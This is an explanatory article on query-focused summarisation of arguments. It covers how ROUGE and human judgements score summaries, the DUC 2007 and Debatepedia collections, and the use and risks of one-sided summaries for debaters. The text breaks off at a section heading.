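# Query-focused summarisation of arguments: producing summaries that support one side of a debate

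## Background: how automatic summaries are made and scored

Query-focused summarisation shortens a text by keeping what is relevant to a query, which is a topic, question or claim that the user supplies with the text. Some papers call it query-based summarisation. When the text is argumentative, the query can be a claim that takes a side, and the summary can then keep only what supports that side, much as a competitive debater reads aloud only the useful lines of an article. The methods, and the usual way of scoring the results, come from research on automatic summarisation in general.

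A generic summary covers the main points of a text without a query to indicate what interests the reader. *Diversity driven Attention Model for Query-based Abstractive Summarization* (Nema, Khapra and colleagues, 2017) illustrates how a query-focused summary differs, using a document about the Super Bowl, the championship match of American football. A generic summary would have to report the match, but a summary for the query "How was the half-time show?" would leave the match out. *Surveying the Landscape of Text Summarization with Deep Learning* (2023) likewise notes that a query-focused summary may drop a document's central information and keep a minor detail that answers the query. *Text Summarization with Latent Queries* (Xu and Lapata, 2021) lists keywords, natural questions and strings of several questions among the forms of query in use.

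Summaries can also be extractive or abstractive. An extractive summary copies words or sentences from the source, while an abstractive summary puts the content into new wording. *A Systematic Survey of Text Summarization* (Zhang, Yu and Zhang, 2024) gives an example of each for a news story about Nik Wallenda, a high-wire performer who planned to walk on top of a turning observation wheel in Florida. The extractive version copies three whole sentences from the story. It begins with the leftover caption "Tough challenge" and never gives Wallenda's full name, because the sentences containing it were not selected. The abstractive version names him at once and covers his age, family and earlier walks in a single sentence.

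Copying keeps each sentence accurate but often separates it from context it needs. In *Query Focused Abstractive Summarization*, Baumel, Eyal and Elhadad (2018) tried to measure how often sentences depend on context, using a collection of news articles. They counted a sentence as dependent if it opened with a connective such as "however" or referred back to something in an earlier sentence. Fewer than 11% of the sentences had neither feature. Extracting whole sentences also brings in the irrelevant parts of long ones. Abstractive systems avoid both problems, but their new wording may include claims that the source does not contain, which researchers call hallucination.

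Single-document summarisation starts from one text, and multi-document summarisation starts from a set of texts, usually on one topic. A multi-document summariser has to remove repetition and, as *An Empirical Comparison of Text Summarization* (2025) points out, deal with information that may conflict. Texts from a debate usually contain such conflicts.

### The task as a formula

Let d stand for the document and y for a possible summary. A generic summariser looks for the summary that is most probable given the document:

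$$y^* = \arg\max_y \; p(y \mid d)$$

The expression p(y | d) reads "the probability of y given d", and "arg max" picks out the y for which that probability is highest. The probability is the one that a model assigns after learning from examples of documents and their summaries. A query-focused summariser has the query q to work with as well:

$$y^* = \arg\max_y \; p(y \mid q, d)$$

Xu and Lapata connect the two by treating generic summarisation as the special case in which the query is empty.

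No system can compare every possible summary, so the usual approach splits the probability into one factor per word. For a summary of m words, Nema and colleagues write

$$p(y \mid q, d) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} p(y_t \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}, q, d)$$

*Domain Adaptation with Pre-trained Transformers for Query Focused Abstractive Text Summarization* (Laskar, Hoque and Huang, 2021) includes a short example in which the query asks about the benefit of reality shows and the summary is "Reality show generates revenues." The summary's probability is the product of four factors, each the probability of the next word given the query, the document and the words already in place: "reality" as the first word, "show" after "reality", "generates" after "reality show", and "revenues" after "reality show generates".

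A model can ignore the query q even though q appears in the formula. If the document alone is enough to predict the summaries in the training examples, the model can assign them high probability without using the query, and p(y | q, d) then equals p(y | d) in practice. The formula also has no separate term for taking a side, so the system's examples or instructions determine whether it responds to a claim by selecting support for it or anything on the same subject.

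### How a neural network writes a summary

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. More exactly, the model gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In the textbook's simplified illustration, with a vocabulary of only four words, the text so far is "So long and thanks for" and the model assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". The program chooses one of the words, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. It stops at a special end marker or at a length limit. (In practice the units are tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words.)

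The program can take the most probable word every time, which gives the same output for the same input, or it can draw a word at random according to the probabilities. Jurafsky and Martin report that current large models mostly use some form of random draw, because always taking the most probable word produces generic and repetitive text. The same model can therefore produce two different summaries of the same article for the same query.

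Many summarisation networks have two parts, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder converts each word of the input into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the word together with its context. The decoder writes the summary one word at a time. Attention lets the decoder use the source text as it writes, by giving each input word a weight at every step. The weights are positive and add up to one. The network multiplies each input word's vector by its weight, adds up the results and passes the sum, called the context vector, to the decoder. When a decoder is about to write "revenues" in the reality-show example, most of the weight should ideally be on the part of the source about revenues, and little on the part about the BBC's documentaries. Attention is also an obvious place to bring in the query, because raising the weights of the words relevant to it steers the summary towards them.

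In the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current systems, each word also attends to the other words in the text. Laskar and colleagues point out that the computation this requires grows with the square of the input's length. Models of that period therefore could not take in a large set of documents at once, and systems had to select passages first or work through the documents one by one.

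Today's large language models, such as GPT and Claude, are decoders without a separate encoder. The prompt combines the instruction, the query and the document into one text, and the model generates the summary as a continuation of it.

Researchers train a summarisation network on source texts paired with human-written summaries, called reference summaries, and with queries where the collection has them. At each position in a reference summary, the network receives the correct preceding words and assigns a probability to the word that comes next. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, to raise this probability, and repeats the adjustment over the whole collection.

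This takes many examples. CNN/Daily Mail, a widely used collection of generic news summaries, has about 286,000 articles, but the classic collections with queries are far smaller. Researchers therefore usually train the network in two stages. The first, pre-training, gives it general knowledge from plentiful data. In the standard sense, which Jurafsky and Martin use, pre-training means repeatedly predicting the next word in an enormous body of ordinary text, which needs no labelling because the text itself supplies the right answers. The second stage, fine-tuning, continues the training on a smaller set of examples of the target task.

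The summarisation literature uses "pre-training" more loosely. Laskar and colleagues, for instance, describe pre-training a model on generic summaries before fine-tuning it on query-focused ones, although part of that model had already been pre-trained in the standard sense. The difference matters for working out where a system could have learned to use a query, because a collection of generic summaries contains no queries.

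Developers fine-tune large language models on many kinds of instructions, each paired with a suitable response. A model trained this way will summarise on request without being given examples of the task, which researchers call zero-shot use. In few-shot use, the prompt includes a few worked examples, and the model's parameters do not change.

### ROUGE

Researchers usually score summaries with ROUGE, a family of measures that count the words or word sequences a system's output shares with a reference summary. Nema and colleagues give an example short enough to score by hand. The query is whether euthanasia is better than withdrawing life support. The reference summary is "The alternative to euthanasia is a natural death without life support." An early network produced "the large to euthanasia is a natural death life life use".

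ROUGE-1 counts single words. The two sentences share eight: "the", "to", "euthanasia", "is", "a", "natural", "death" and "life". The output contains "life" twice, but the reference has it once, so it counts once. Three numbers follow from the count. Recall is the number of shared words divided by the length of the reference, here 8/11. Precision is the number of shared words divided by the length of the output, which is also 8/11 because the output happens to have eleven words too. F1 combines the two:

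$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

All three come to 0.73. Papers usually multiply scores by 100, so they would report this as 72.7, which is high for a string of words that makes no sense.

The other ROUGE measures take some account of word order. ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words. Each sentence has ten such pairs and they share five, from "to euthanasia" to "natural death", so the score is 0.50. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Here that series is the same eight words, so the score is again 0.73. ROUGE-SU4 counts single words together with pairs of words that have at most four other words between them. "Natural" and "life" match as a pair, although the reference has two words between them and the output only one. The sentences share 31 of 51 units,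 so the score is 0.61.

An output longer than the reference can have high recall but low precision. For example, a system that returned the 39-word source passage unchanged would include nine of the reference's eleven words.

| Text scored with ROUGE-1 | Length in words | Words shared with reference | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network's output | 11 | 8 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
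| The source passage, copied whole | 39 | 9 | 0.82 | 0.23 | 0.36 |

The unshortened source scores higher than the network on recall alone. Extra words can add matches but never remove them, so recall alone favours longer summaries. Extra words that don't match the reference lower precision, and therefore also lower F1, which combines precision and recall.

Baumel and colleagues tested their system on Debatepedia, a collection of one-sentence debate summaries. It obtained a ROUGE-1 recall of 53.09, against 41.26 for the model that Nema and colleagues had trained on the same collection. Baumel and colleagues cautioned that their summaries were ten times longer than required and that precision was very low. Nema and colleagues had reported only recall, so the two systems could not be compared on precision.

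Recall is a fair measure when every system must keep to the same length, as at the Document Understanding Conferences (DUC), a series of shared evaluations of summarisers. According to *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022), DUC strictly limited output length and from 2005 onwards reported ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-SU4 recall. Most later work reports the F1 of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L, usually without a length limit. A ROUGE-2 score from DUC is therefore a different quantity from most later ROUGE-2 scores, even where tables give them the same name.

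Software settings also affect the scores. If a system writes "Reality shows generate revenues" where the reference has "Reality show generates revenues", a program that compares exact words counts two matches out of four. A program that first reduces words to their stems, so that "shows" becomes "show", counts four. *CiteBench* (2022), a study of systems that write citation text for scientific papers, traced a difference of about three points in ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L to two software packages, one of which applied stemming by default. A gap of that size between two papers may therefore be due entirely to the scoring software rather than the models.

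Synonyms do not raise a ROUGE score, and a summary that reverses the reference's position can still score well if it keeps most of the reference's words. Gehrmann and colleagues cite an experiment on 100 news summaries in which ROUGE had no significant correlation with human ratings of relevance or faithfulness (whether the summary agrees with its source). They also found that every paper introducing a new summarisation model at the main computational linguistics conferences of 2021 used ROUGE, and that 69% used no other automatic measure.

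Alternatively, people or other language models can judge the summaries. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of judge to evaluate five large models from early 2026. The judges rated informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness separately on a scale from 1 to 5, and ranked each model's summary against the others and a human-written one. Human annotators preferred the human-written summary in 66% to 90% of the pairings, depending on the model, and the language-model judges preferred it in 70% to 95%. However, the human annotators rated two of the models higher than the human writers on coherence. Asking only for an overall preference can hide such differences, since a fluent summary may win despite leaving out what the reader needed. Language models tend to favour their own output, so Liu and colleagues discarded each model's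 judgements of its own summaries.

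## What it means to summarise an argument for one side

American policy debate is a competition in which high-school teams argue about one broad government policy for a whole year. Judges usually decide a round on the details of the evidence, so teams read out as much of it as they can. They store the evidence on cards, each with a claim, a cited source text and underlining that marks the words to read aloud. Roush and Balaji (2020), in *DebateSum*, turned a large archive of these cards into a dataset. They also said debaters would find it very useful to have a program that extracts from a text only what supports their claim. "Some evidence will make arguments for both sides", they write, and a debater would ideally read out only the parts that favour their position.

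Roush and Balaji call this problem query-focused summarisation, and they cite earlier work on it by Nema and colleagues, Baumel and colleagues, and Xu and Lapata (2020). They had reservations about those systems because the summaries are abstractive, while a debater needs the source's own words, and because the training collections, such as DUC 2007 and Debatepedia, are comparatively small. A more basic mismatch is that the queries in those two collections aren't requests for support for a claim.

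### Topics, questions and claims

The literature uses "query-focused summarisation" for at least three requests: keep what concerns a topic, answer a question, and support a claim. Relevance is enough for a topic. If d is the document, s a sentence in it and q the topic, the material to keep is

$$K_{\text{topic}} = \{\, s \in d : s \text{ is relevant to } q \,\}$$

For a claim c, the material to keep has to meet a second condition:

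$$K_{\text{claim}} = \{\, s \in d : s \text{ is relevant to } c \ \text{ and } \ \text{stance}(s, c) = \text{for} \,\}$$

Without the condition on stance, the summariser would also keep arguments against the claim, since they are as relevant to it as arguments in its favour.

The answer to a question may favour either side of a debate or both, and the DUC queries are questions of this kind. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the conferences, and its call for participation, *DUC 2007*, gives the example "What are the advantages and disadvantages of same-sex schools". A summary that gave only the advantages would not answer it. Overview slides by Hoa Trang Dang of NIST show a topic used in the 2007 evaluation, on the international treaty banning land mines. A summary for this topic had to cover which countries had signed the treaty, which had refused and why, and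 how effective it had been. Evidence that the treaty worked and evidence that it failed would both belong in the summary.

Debatepedia is closer to what debaters need, because its texts are arguments. But the queries Nema and colleagues print are mostly yes/no questions, such as "Does algae biofuel take up too much land?", which don't indicate which answer the user wants to support. The source passages in their examples already take a side. Both passages under the land question argue that algae need little land, and the passage under "Is gay marriage a civil right?" argues that it is one. A system can therefore produce the right one-sided summary by shortening the passage, without choosing between sides. Work on the two collections addresses how a query can influence a summary, but leaves out the step Roush and Balaji wanted, separating support from opposition within one text.

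Some later work explicitly asks for a summary that supports one side. *ORCHID* (2024), a collection of Chinese debates, includes a task in which the system receives a whole debate and has to summarise only the designated side, pro or con. *PerSphere* (2024) prompts a language model with a claim and a document and asks for a one-sentence summary "to support the claim".

A search program can find claims relevant to a debate without finding those on the requested side. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Relevance*, tested retrievers, which are programs that find the texts in a collection that best match a query. They used pairs of queries that differed only in the side wanted, such as a request for a claim supporting allowing military recruitment in schools and a request for one opposing it. The best retriever placed the right claim among its first five results 52.1% of the time, averaged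 over the two sides. When the query named no side, between 55% and 66% of the relevant claims that the retrievers found were supporting ones, although the collection held equal numbers for and against.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that often only one or two words in the query convey the side, and the rest of the query outweighs them. Still, *Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives* (2024) reports that retrievers return more texts on a given side when the query states that side's position. These retrievers date from 2024 or earlier, and they select texts rather than write summaries. But a summariser that picks sentences by their similarity to the query could make the same error.

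### One passage and seven summaries

The following invented passage argues both ways about free buses:

> Making city buses free would help people who cannot afford a car. When one city abolished its fares, passenger numbers rose by a third within a year. But most of the new passengers used to walk or cycle, so car traffic barely fell. Free travel also costs the city its fare income, which may mean fewer buses. In cities where fares bring in little money, free buses are probably worth trying. Elsewhere, the same money would do more good spent on more frequent services.

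The one-sided summaries in the table take the claim "Cities should make their buses free."

| Request | Summary |
|---|---|
| Generic | Free buses are probably worth trying where fares bring in little money, but elsewhere more frequent services would be a better use of the money. |
| Topic: bus passengers | Free buses would help people who cannot afford a car. In one city passenger numbers rose by a third, but most of the new passengers had previously walked or cycled. |
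| Question: do free buses reduce car traffic? | Barely, in one city, because most of the new passengers had previously walked or cycled. |
| Balanced | For: free buses would help people who cannot afford a car, and in one city passenger numbers rose by a third. Against: the city loses its fare income, and car traffic barely fell. |
| One-sided, for the claim | Free buses would help people who cannot afford a car. When one city dropped its fares, passenger numbers rose by a third within a year. Where fares bring in little money, free buses are probably worth trying. |
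| One-sided, against the claim | Free buses cost a city its fare income, which may mean fewer buses. In one city most of the new passengers had previously walked or cycled, so car traffic barely fell. Except where fares bring in little money, more frequent services would do more good. |
| Misstates the source | Free buses would help people who cannot afford a car, attract more passengers and take large numbers of cars off the road. |

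The topic summary contains material for both sides, as expected when material is selected only for relevance. The answer to the question favours opponents of free buses, but only because of what the passage reports about traffic. A question about who benefits from free buses would have produced a point in favour of them, so the choice of question can tilt a summary even when the question names no side. The generic summary gives the author's conclusion, while the balanced summary omits it and gives two points for each side.

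Ri, Deas and McKeown (2025), in *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization*, offer a way to describe the differences in numbers. They study summaries of one political perspective on a topic, and define two measures by counting key points, the main arguments for that perspective:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{k_g}{|K|} \qquad\qquad \text{perspective faithfulness} = \frac{k_g}{k_g + k_b}$$

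Here |K| is the number of key points in the source that support the perspective, k_g is the number of those points in the summary, and k_b is the number of points in the summary that come from the other side or reverse the source's meaning.

The bus passage has three points in favour of the claim: help for people who cannot afford a car, the rise in passengers, and the recommendation for cities where fares bring in little. The one-sided summary for the claim contains all three and nothing else, so it scores 1 on both coverage and perspective faithfulness. The balanced summary contains two of the three and two opposing points, so it scores 0.67 on coverage and 0.50 on perspective faithfulness. The misstated summary contains two of the three and the false point about cars, so it scores 0.67 on both.

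The misstated summary therefore scores higher on perspective faithfulness than the balanced one, even though everything in the balanced summary is accurate. A true point from the wrong side lowers the score as much as a false point does. This matters less in Ri and colleagues' setting, where the articles are already sorted by perspective. When a source argues both sides, an evaluator has to check separately whether a summary keeps to its side and whether it is true to the text.

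### Selecting and distorting

Debate leagues have had to decide how much a speaker may leave out. The National Speech & Debate Association's *High School Unified Manual* (2025), whose rules govern much of American high-school debate, lets debaters skip words when reading evidence aloud. The skipped words must stay in the written text, where opponents and judges can check them, and debaters must mark which parts they read. They may not replace omitted words with an ellipsis unless the original has one.

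The manual defines distortion as adding or deleting words in the evidence so that the author's conclusion changes significantly, for example by deleting "not". A debater who does this loses the debate and is disqualified from the tournament. Debaters also lose the round for relying on a "straw argument", which means attributing to an author a view that the author introduced only to refute or characterise. If the bus passage had begun "Supporters promise that free buses will empty the roads" and then rejected the promise, a debater who quoted the opening as the author's opinion would break this rule without changing a word.

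Dropped qualifiers are harder to judge. The passage says, "In cities where fares bring in little money, free buses are probably worth trying." A debater could underline and read only "free buses are worth trying". Those words all appear in the source in that order, but the author recommends something else for every other city. The opposite side can do the same by dropping "Elsewhere" from the last sentence, so that the preference for more frequent services seems to apply to all cities.

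The two readings appear to fall outside the association's definition of distortion, which covers changes to the written evidence, because the full sentence is still on the card. The rules of NCFCA, a Christian debate league in the United States, are stricter. Under its *Debate Definitions*, distortion includes using part of a quotation in a way that no longer fits the author's position, and reading out only those five words would do that.

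The stricter rule suits automatic summaries better because their readers often see only the output, whereas an opponent in a debate can ask for the card. A reasonable test is whether the author would still assert each statement as it appears in the summary. Omitting "within a year" from the sentence on passenger numbers passes, because the author would still agree that they rose by a third. Omitting "in cities where fares bring in little money" fails, because the author wouldn't make the claim without that condition. A one-sided summary may leave out all the author's objections to free buses, provided it doesn't present what remains as the author's overall verdict.

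Language models drop qualifiers even when nobody has asked them to support a claim. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific texts they summarised. They looked for three changes:

- a statement about a specific group or number of people becomes a statement about people in general;
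- a past-tense result becomes a present-tense one;
- a finding becomes a recommendation.

The odds of such a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries of full medical articles as in summaries by human experts. Asking for accuracy did not reliably help. With a simple prompt, ChatGPT-4o's summaries of medical abstracts contained broad conclusions 45 percentage points more often than the abstracts themselves. With a prompt that warned against inaccuracies, the gap grew to 60 points. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the gap fell from 11 points to 4.

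The count includes some mild changes, such as turning "patients improved" into "patients improve". The models date from March 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current ones. Still, the most common change was dropping a number or quantity that limited who the finding applied to, much like a debater dropping the condition about fares. A request to support a claim would add a reason to drop such limits, because a finding usually sounds stronger without them.

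### Summaries of debates that take no side

Researchers have also summarised both sides of a debate together. In *From Arguments to Key Points* (2020), Bar-Haim, Eden and colleagues summarised large collections of short arguments as lists of key points for and against a proposal, and gave the number of arguments that made each point. They used 7,000 arguments from members of the public on 28 controversial topics. A professional debater wrote up to seven key points for each side of each topic without seeing the arguments, and about eight annotators then judged which key points each argument matched.

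At least 60% of the annotators agreed on a match for 72.5% of the arguments. Their votes were split on another 22.8%, and 4.7% matched no key point. So a few points that an expert can predict in advance cover most of what people argue. In the debate on banning homeschooling, the most common key point, matched by 61 arguments, was that mainstream schools are essential for social skills. The most common point against a ban, matched by 28, was that parents should be allowed to choose their children's education. But across all the listed key points, opponents of a ban had slightly more matches, 115 to 105. These counts measure how often people make a point, not how good it is.

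In a second 2020 paper, *Quantitative Argument Summarization and Beyond*, Bar-Haim, Kantor and colleagues extracted the key points automatically and reported results comparable to a human expert's. The pro or con key points alone are already a one-sided summary. But they summarise many people's opinions, and each argument in the collection takes a single side, which annotators have labelled. An article that argues both ways has no such labels, so a system would first have to work out which sentences support which side.

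Another approach is to select sentences from the original text. In *Gold Standard Online Debates Summaries and First Experiments Towards Automatic Summarization*, Sanchan, Aker and Bontcheva (2017) collected 341 comments from online debates about climate change and asked annotators to pick the 20% of sentences that best summarised each comment. They didn't ask annotators to support a particular side, so a summary would normally take the same side as the comment's writer.

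The annotators often chose different sentences. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), was 0.28. Counting sentences with similar meanings as matches raised it to only about 0.36. Even a comment of a few sentences has no single correct generic summary for a system to learn. In his later thesis, *Domain-Focused Summarization of Polarized Debates* (2018), Sanchan tested seven ways of presenting a whole debate. Readers preferred a bar chart of the main topics, linked to pairs of contradictory sentences from the two sides.

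In *Objective Argument Summarization in Search*, Ziegenbein, Syed and colleagues (2024) aimed for neutral language in the short snippets that argument search engines show for each result. Many arguments on the web are rude or emotional. The researchers first condensed each argument to a gist, meant to be about two sentences, and then had a language model rewrite the gist in more appropriate language. Five evaluators saw pairs of snippets, with and without the rewriting, and in 89% of 495 comparisons they chose the rewritten one as the one they would be more likely to click on.

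The result is neutral in tone but keeps the argument's position. In one example, an angry post against banning teenage sexuality becomes a calm appeal for accurate information and open communication between parents and children. A reader could easily mistake such a snippet for a balanced summary. The rewriting also moved the text further from its source, and Ziegenbein and colleagues acknowledge that a snippet can lose the essence of the original. The evaluators in the click test saw only the topic and the snippets, so their preference doesn't show that the snippets were accurate.

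### The case for and against one-sided summaries

Debaters need one-sided summaries because they have to prepare a case for each side. Roush and Balaji note that each team argues both sides of the year's policy equally often over a tournament. The opposing team presents the evidence that a one-sided card leaves out, and the judge can examine the cards afterwards. Lawyers and campaigners likewise gather support for a position that someone else will contest. Selecting material by stance can help with this kind of writing. When Zhao and colleagues made a retriever more sensitive to the side requested, essays that language models wrote from its results matched their assigned viewpoint more closely.

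One-sided summaries are also useful to people who haven't made up their minds. Someone who favours free buses can ask for the best case against them. In the example above, the summary against the claim includes the finding that car traffic barely fell. The generic summary omits it because the author's conclusion doesn't mention it. Two summaries, one for each side, can preserve arguments that a single generic summary would drop.

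The main objection to one-sided summaries is that readers may not notice what is missing. In *The illusion of information adequacy*, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) asked 1,261 people whether a fictional school whose water supply was drying up should merge with another school or stay separate. A control group read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral point. The others read the neutral point and only one side's arguments.

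People who had read only one side felt just as competent to decide as the control group, and rated their information just as adequate. They were also more confident in their recommendations (71 out of 100, against 65). The side they had read strongly affected their advice. In the control group, 55% recommended merging. That share was about 33 percentage points higher among people who had read only the case for merging, and about 32 points lower among those who had read only the case for staying separate.

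Half of the one-sided readers then read the other side's arguments. About two-thirds kept their original recommendation, but enough changed their minds that support for merging was again similar to the control group's. Average confidence fell slightly. The harm was therefore largely reversible in this experiment, though the question was unfamiliar and few people would have had firm views on it.

The participants had not asked for one side of the case, whereas a debater who requests support for a claim knows that the summary is one-sided. But someone who later receives the summary without the claim may mistake it for a generic summary of the source. Keeping the claim and a link to the full text with the summary would at least let that reader check what it leaves out.

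## The two original test collections: DUC 2007 and Debatepedia

DUC 2007 and Debatepedia, which Roush and Balaji considered too small, have different origins. For DUC, assessors at NIST chose news articles, wrote questions about them and wrote the reference summaries by hand. Nema and colleagues took the Debatepedia collection from a website whose contributors had already gathered the arguments and given each one a heading.

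### The DUC task and one of its topics

NIST had run DUC since 2001, at first with several kinds of news summary, and in 2004 a planning committee recommended tasks with a clear practical use. According to Dang's *Overview of DUC 2005*, the first proposal, a report-writing exercise about natural disasters, met with little enthusiasm. NIST chose a simpler task for 2005 and kept it, with small changes, for 2006 and 2007. A system had to read a set of articles and answer a complex question about them, one that needed more than a name, date or quantity, in no more than 250 words. People who summarise the same articles often select different things, and NIST hoped that a shared question would make their summaries more alike.

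In 2005 the assessors wrote 50 topics, each with 25 to 50 articles from the *Los Angeles Times* and the *Financial Times*. One topic asked what American tobacco companies had done to expand abroad in the early 1990s, and how their parent companies had fared. Each topic had a setting, "specific" or "general", for the level of detail wanted. The assessors found that the word limit affected their choices much more than this setting, and two of them ignored the setting, so NIST dropped it the next year. Each human summary took about five hours to write.

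NIST's *DUC 2007 Task, Documents for Summarization, and Measures* describes the procedure for the last round. Ten assessors developed 45 topics on subjects that interested them. For each topic, the assessor chose 25 relevant articles published between 1996 and 2000 by the Associated Press, the *New York Times* and the Chinese news agency Xinhua. Four assessors, including the topic's author, then each wrote a summary of about 250 words. The systems received the topic and the articles and had to work without human help. NIST cut off anything beyond 250 words and gave no bonus for a shorter summary.

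The topic on land mines comes from the overview slides, *Document Understanding Conference DUC 2007* (Dang, 2007):

| Part of the topic | Content |
|---|---|
| Number | D0715D |
| Title | International Land Mine Ban Treaty |
| Questions (paraphrased) | Which countries have signed the Ottawa Treaty against anti-personnel mines, and how many have ratified it? Which have refused to sign, and for what reasons? How effective has the treaty been? |

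Most of this can be answered with facts, and only the last question is open to disagreement. The assessor had already picked out the 25 relevant articles, so a system's task was to find the few sentences in them that answered each question and fit them into 250 words without repetition.

### How people judged the summaries

The main human judgement was responsiveness, the amount of information in a summary that helps answer the topic's questions. One assessor, normally the topic's author, scored every summary for that topic from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good).

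The 2005 scale had been relative, so assessors had to give each of the five scores to at least one summary. They found it hard to sort more than 36 summaries into five groups. For 20 of the 2005 topics, a second assessor also scored the summaries. The two assessors often scored the same summary differently, but their average scores for each system produced similar rankings (a rank correlation of 0.78, where 1 means identical rankings). The averages are therefore more dependable than the score of any one summary.

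The assessors also gave five separate scores for readability, on the same scale of 1 to 5:

- grammar;
- absence of repetition;
- clarity about who or what each name and pronoun refers to;
- focus;
- structure and coherence.

None of the five measures whether a summary answers the question. "Focus" means that the sentences of a summary belong together, so a well-written summary that answers the wrong question could score 5 on all of them.

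Volunteers from the competing teams and other research groups added a more detailed check of content, called pyramid scoring, for 23 of the topics. They first divided the four reference summaries into content units, each of which is a single piece of information. The weight of a unit is the number of reference summaries that contain it, from 1 to 4. They then marked which units appeared in a system's summary. The score is

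$$\text{pyramid score} = \frac{D}{W}$$

where D is the total weight of the units found in the system's summary. W is the highest total that a summary could reach with N units, where N is the average number of units in a human summary.

As an invented example, suppose N is 4 and the four heaviest units on land mines weigh 4, 4, 3 and 2, so W is 13. A system's summary contains the United States' refusal to sign (weight 4), the reason for it (weight 3) and a detail that only one assessor included (weight 1). D is therefore 8, and the score is 8/13, or 0.62.

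A unit's weight depends on how many assessors included it, whichever side it supports. If all four assessors reported both a success and a failure of the treaty, the two units would each have a weight of 4, and a summary that covered only one side would lose the other unit's weight.

The method is laborious. According to NIST's *Pyramid Analysis for DUC2007*, building the units for one topic took four to six hours, and marking 13 summaries against them took about seven more. For 23 topics, that is 250 to 300 hours.

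ROUGE takes almost no effort by comparison, and in 2007 the systems' average ROUGE-2 scores correlated strongly with their average responsiveness scores (0.88). But some systems ranked very differently on the two measures. The system with the highest ROUGE-2 score came 13th on responsiveness, and the one that came third on responsiveness was 14th on ROUGE-2.

### How the systems did

The 2005 results were poor. Dang (2006), in *DUC 2005*, reports that even the best systems had difficulty finding sentences that answered the question, rather than sentences typical of the articles in general. NIST had included a baseline that copied the first 250 words of the most recent article. Only eight of the 31 systems were significantly more responsive than this baseline, and every human summariser was significantly better than every system.

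Most of the 2005 systems ranked sentences by relevance to the topic and copied the best ones, skipping those that repeated earlier material. Some first broke the topic into simpler questions and looked for sentences that answered each one. Few reworded anything. Summaries made of copied sentences had little repetition but very poor structure. The baseline did better on structure because its 250 words were a continuous passage by one journalist.

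The best system of 2007 averaged 3.40 for responsiveness, up from 3.08 for the best system of 2006, although the topics were different. Summaries that just copied the opening of the latest article averaged 1.87. Human summaries still scored much higher, with averages from 4.50 to 4.94 depending on the writer.

NIST added a second baseline in 2007, a generic summariser that had come top in 2004 and did not use the questions. It averaged 2.71 and came 17th of 32. Only two systems were significantly more responsive, and Dang concluded from their lead that "topic focus matters". But the baseline still reached the middle of the table, probably because the assessors had chosen all 25 articles for their relevance to the topic, so the articles' main points often formed part of the answer.

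The slides show the land mine summaries from those two leading systems, numbered 4 and 23. Both read like a series of sentences from different articles. System 23's summary lists Burkina Faso as the 40th country to ratify the treaty and, in the next sentence, Namibia as the 24th. Neither summary gives a final number. System 4's summary includes the United States' reason for wanting mines, which was to deter a North Korean invasion of South Korea. System 23's mentions that the United States did not sign but gives no reason. Both summaries received 4 for responsiveness because the five-point scale is too coarse to reflect this difference.

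Dang also estimated an overall score, using weights derived from the 2006 judgements:

| Quality | Weight | System 4 | System 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.65 | 4 | 4 |
| Structure and coherence | 0.20 | 4 | 3 |
| Clear reference | 0.07 | 4 | 4 |
| Grammar | 0.05 | 5 | 5 |
| Focus | 0.02 | 4 | 4 |
| Absence of repetition | 0.01 | 4 | 3 |
| Overall | 1.00 | 4.05 | 3.84 |

System 4 selected two points about the treaty's effectiveness, both unfavourable. Several countries that had signed but not ratified the treaty were reportedly still laying mines, and the weapons seemed as popular as ever. This summary would suit a debater arguing that the treaty had failed, but not one defending it. None of the scores measures which side a summary favours. Testing one-sided summaries on this topic would require writing a claim for each side and new reference summaries for each claim.

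### How Nema and colleagues built the Debatepedia collection

Debatepedia is an online encyclopedia of debates. According to *MODS* (2025), each page covers a broad topic, such as a carbon tax, and users collect documents arguing for and against it. Nema and colleagues found no existing collection for abstractive summarisation with queries, so they made one from this site. They used 663 debates in 53 overlapping categories, such as law, health and religion. Each debate had about five queries on average, and each query had about four documents. This gave 12,695 triples of a query, a document and a summary. On average, the query is 10 words long, the document 66 and the summary 11.

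The page on algae biofuel, a fuel made from the oil in algae, has seven queries. They cover its cost, land use, water use and effect on ecosystems, whether algae are a good way to clean coal, and how the fuel compares with solar power and other biofuels. The query on land use has at least two triples:

| Part of the triple | First triple | Second triple |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Land-use: Does algae biofuel take up too much land? | Land-use: Does algae biofuel take up too much land? |
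| Document (paraphrased) | Algae give 30 times as much energy per acre as crops grown on land. A plot as big as a two-car garage can produce more oil than a football field of soybeans. | Ponds of algae could yield 30 to 100 times as much biodiesel per acre as corn, soy or palm oil. Stacks of clear tubes, called photo-bioreactors, need even less land. |
| Summary | Algae yields much more biofuel per acre than other fuels | Algae photo-bioreactors require very little land |

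In both triples, the summary is the heading above the passage on the website. Using these headings allowed Nema and colleagues to obtain thousands of reference summaries, whereas a single DUC summary took five hours to write. The pairs also resemble debate cards, which have a short claim above the evidence for it, but the words to read aloud are not underlined.

However, a contributor's heading has a different purpose from a summary. It states the point the passage is meant to prove and may leave out everything else. It may also go beyond the passage or, as in some of the faulty items below, hardly summarise it at all.

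### What the triples leave out

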